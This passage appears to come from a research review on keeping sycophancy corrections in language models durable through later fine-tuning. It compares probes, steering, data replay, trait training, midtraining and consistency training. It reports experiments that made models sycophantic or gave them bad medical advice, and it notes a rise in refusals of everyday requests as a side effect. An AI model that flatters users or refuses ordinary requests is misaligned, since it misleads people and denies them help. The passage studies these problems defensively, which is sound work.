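Probes can still detect sycophancy after training, though the original direction works less well. Its score for separating sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples fell from 0.981 to 0.931, where 1 is perfect. A newly trained linear probe scored perfectly throughout. A developer could therefore keep monitoring a shaped model but should retrain the probe. The results also show that the model retains information about sycophancy, as one would expect from a method that only restricts how that information is used.

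This comes closer than most experiments to testing durability, because the DPO run is effectively later training and the shaped and unshaped models start from the same checkpoint. But nobody had corrected that checkpoint for sycophancy, and the main experiments end with the shaped run, so they don't show what would happen if the developer trained the model again without the penalty.

The paper's theory gives some idea. In a simple linear network, Fel and colleagues block the direction that carries an unwanted feature and let training continue. The network starts to encode the feature in another direction, at a rate proportional to

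average of (prediction error × unwanted feature)

This is zero only when the feature no longer helps to explain the errors. They saw the same thing in an image classifier that could identify land birds and waterbirds from the background alone. When the penalty used only the original direction, information about the background moved to a new one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this shift, and accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from about 85% to 95%. In OLMo, the sycophancy direction drifted early in training and then settled, and the penalty worked with either a fixed or a recomputed direction.

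If the theory applies here, another round of DPO on similar data without the penalty would increase sycophancy again, so the developer would need to apply the penalty every time. Shaping mostly changed the weights in the few layers leading up to the penalised one. Copying five layers from the shaped model into the ordinary DPO model apparently transferred about three quarters of the benefit. Later training that altered those layers might undo much of the benefit.

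### Steering during fine-tuning

Preventative steering, a method from *Persona Vectors* (2025), is meant for fine-tuning on data that contains the unwanted trait. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues on sycophancy and refusal, the developer adds a sycophancy direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If matching the training replies requires a shift of 3 units along that direction and the added vector supplies 2, the weights have to learn only the remaining 1, which is the only shift left after the vector is removed. Real models are not this linear, but the example shows why a stronger vector should leave less sycophancy behind.

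Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three instruction-tuned models. They fine-tuned each model on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination while applying steering vectors of increasing strength. Without steering, expression of the trained trait rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the greatest steering strength, sycophancy still reached 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. The poor result in the largest model may be partly due to the choice of layer, which the researchers scaled up from the smaller Qwen without testing alternatives.

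General-knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the strength increased. The effect on refusals was less predictable. At the greatest strength, attacks on Llama succeeded 11.9% of the time on one safety test, up from 8.2%, but its compliance with unsafe prompts on another fell by 2 points. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on the second test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

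Fel and colleagues also tried preventative steering during OLMo's DPO stage, using their own sycophancy direction. Steering did better than filtering the data and somewhat worse than reliance shaping. This suggests the method can help even when the examples don't look sycophantic.

Neither group started from a model corrected for sycophancy or trained the steered model again. The vector protects the model only while it is applied. If a company later fine-tuned the model on the same data without the vector, the weights would presumably learn what the vector had been supplying.

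### Mixing correction data back in

Data replay, a simpler safeguard, adds some of the correction examples to each later dataset. Few, if any, sycophancy scores seem to have been published for it, so the case for it depends on related evidence. In an experiment on refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo by Qi and colleagues, adding as many as 1,000 safety examples to harmless data prevented less than half of the damage.

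The homework example from the discussion of task fine-tuning gives an idea of when replay should work. There, u was the model's reliance on the user, w its reliance on working out the answer, and the sycophancy score was 0.10 + 0.15u. Marking homework from students who were always right raised the corrected model's score from 10% to 25%. Now let a share ε of the data consist of correction examples, whose loss is ½u²:

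L = (1 − ε) × ½(u + w − 2)² + ε × ½u²

The minimum is at u = 0 and w = 2 for any ε above zero, so even a little replay eventually restores the correction in full, but it can take a long time. With 5% replay and the same learning rate as before, sycophancy first rises to about 24% within 20 steps, is still at 17% after 300, and falls to 11% only after about 1,000. A short fine-tuning run could therefore end with most of the rebound in place, and the developer might wrongly conclude that replay doesn't work.

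Replay is much less effective when the new data directly rewards agreement. If the task loss is ½(u − 2)², so that the model can fit the data only by relying on the user, the minimum moves to u = 2(1 − ε). With 10% replay, sycophancy ends at 37%, compared with 40% without replay. Limiting it to 25% would require equal amounts of correction and sycophantic data.

Replaying the same correction examples for several model generations is risky because the examples become outdated, as *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* showed in a test with an older model's answers. With consistency training, the developer can keep the questions and generate new answers before each round, but this is safe only if the new answers are still good.

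### Training broader traits

Another approach trains the opposite of sycophancy as part of a wider set of good habits, in the hope that the whole set will be harder to undo. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a language model write realistic conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and education. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, and came with criteria for scoring the response.

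These conversations made up 5% of a reinforcement learning run, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, by 9.1 points on average, than a model given the same amount of training on the standard mix alone. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of evaluations. The gains thus came from what the training rewarded, not just from the subject matter.

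Researchers tested whether the gains would last by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

| Evaluation | Fall in the baseline | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
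| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The differences on the last three rows are large, but the baseline was a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run on the standard mix might have given the same protection. They made a fairer comparison using prompts, though it tested resistance to an instruction rather than to further training. When told to act as a bad medical adviser, the model trained on the standard mix fell from an average health score of 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model fell from 0.455 to about 0.336.

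None of these scores measure sycophancy. If sycophancy followed the same pattern, the broad training would do little against data that explicitly trains the model to be sycophantic, since the HealthBench score fell almost as far with the training as without it. It might do more to stop sycophancy learned in one domain from spreading to others. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary use, with refusals rising from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday conversations.

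### Starting before post-training

Developers can also intervene before instruction tuning. In alignment midtraining, they continue pretraining on documents that describe how an AI system should behave. These documents are meant to shape what the model learns from later training. If this worked for sycophancy, a model might learn from ambiguous conversations to be helpful without also learning to agree with users.

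*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined how well such effects survive. Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages, either by following an egalitarian charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. In the main experiment, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one of the two policies. They then gave it ordinary instruction tuning, and finally trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which both policies led to the same choice.

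When the two policies conflicted in the final test, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the last stage with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, the profit-seeking choice fell less, from 92% to 46%.

In ordinary conversation, the two versions of the charter model described and endorsed the charter about equally often. A model's answer when asked whether it should contradict mistaken users could mislead a developer in the same way.

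Describing a rule also worked much less well than demonstrating it. Two of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but not in the example assignments. The midtrained GLM model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model trained on unrelated documents. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. Documents that only explain why flattery is bad may therefore need to be paired with examples of frank replies.

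Baines and colleagues review earlier findings, which are mixed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that training on documents about the principles behind Claude's behaviour improved its conduct in agentic tests, and that the improvement could last through later reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that midtraining effects tended to disappear during reasoning training. *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026) reports benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure after SFT, the situation most like sycophancy. Differences in the later training may explain some of the disagreement. When Baines and colleagues replaced the final SFT stage with reinforcement learning in a smaller Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, the advantage from midtraining shrank from 34 points to 8.

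This experiment does test durability, but for a policy in a fictional shipping office, and mostly with one run per setting. The result most relevant to sycophancy is that, across the models tested, changing the data mix in the last stage mattered more than large changes in the amount of midtraining. That weakens the case for relying on an early correction alone. It also gives some support to replay, because it suggests that a few clear examples can determine how a model behaves when the rest of the data is ambiguous.

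### Why the order matters

Training a model on its own answers could help preserve a correction, but it could also preserve the sycophancy. Africa and Mani (2026) show this danger in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They first made open models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's answer was always right. Each model then answered new prompts, and a consistency method chose or revised the answers, for example by keeping the most confident of three or asking the model to improve its draft. They then fine-tuned the model on the results.

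In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, this raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points over 25 runs. In the instruction-tuned version, the average change was −0.2 points, also over 25 runs. Africa and Mani conclude that earlier post-training protects against the increase. That may be right, but the average could also be near zero because the instruction-tuned copies had little room to get worse. Across all the sycophantic models in the study, the starting rate averaged 77.6% and varied widely.

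Choosing among answers seems to contribute to sycophancy. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on its single most likely answer, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas revising drafts raised it by 7.8. Using a separate reward model to pick the best answers, a common step in commercial post-training, raised it in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 points on average.

These results appear to contradict the earlier finding that consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. The earlier work used ordinary models, whose answers to plain questions were mostly sound, while theirs were already sycophantic and often reproduced the problem in their own training targets. This doesn't fully explain the results for the two methods both studies used, answer-matching and activation-matching, because their example of a plain prompt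 contains no user's answer to agree with. The models trained with those two methods also averaged only 26% and 28% on a general knowledge test where guessing would score 25%, so their apparent rise in sycophancy may partly reflect damage to the models.

Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before any consistency training, and the evidence on base models supports that order even if the mechanism is uncertain. The same reasoning applies to replay with freshly generated answers. If ordinary fine-tuning has already brought the sycophancy back, training on new answers from that model may reinforce it. It would be safer to generate the answers from the corrected model before the later training begins and to check them against known correct answers. No experiment has yet shown whether consistency training after a correction makes the correction last longer.
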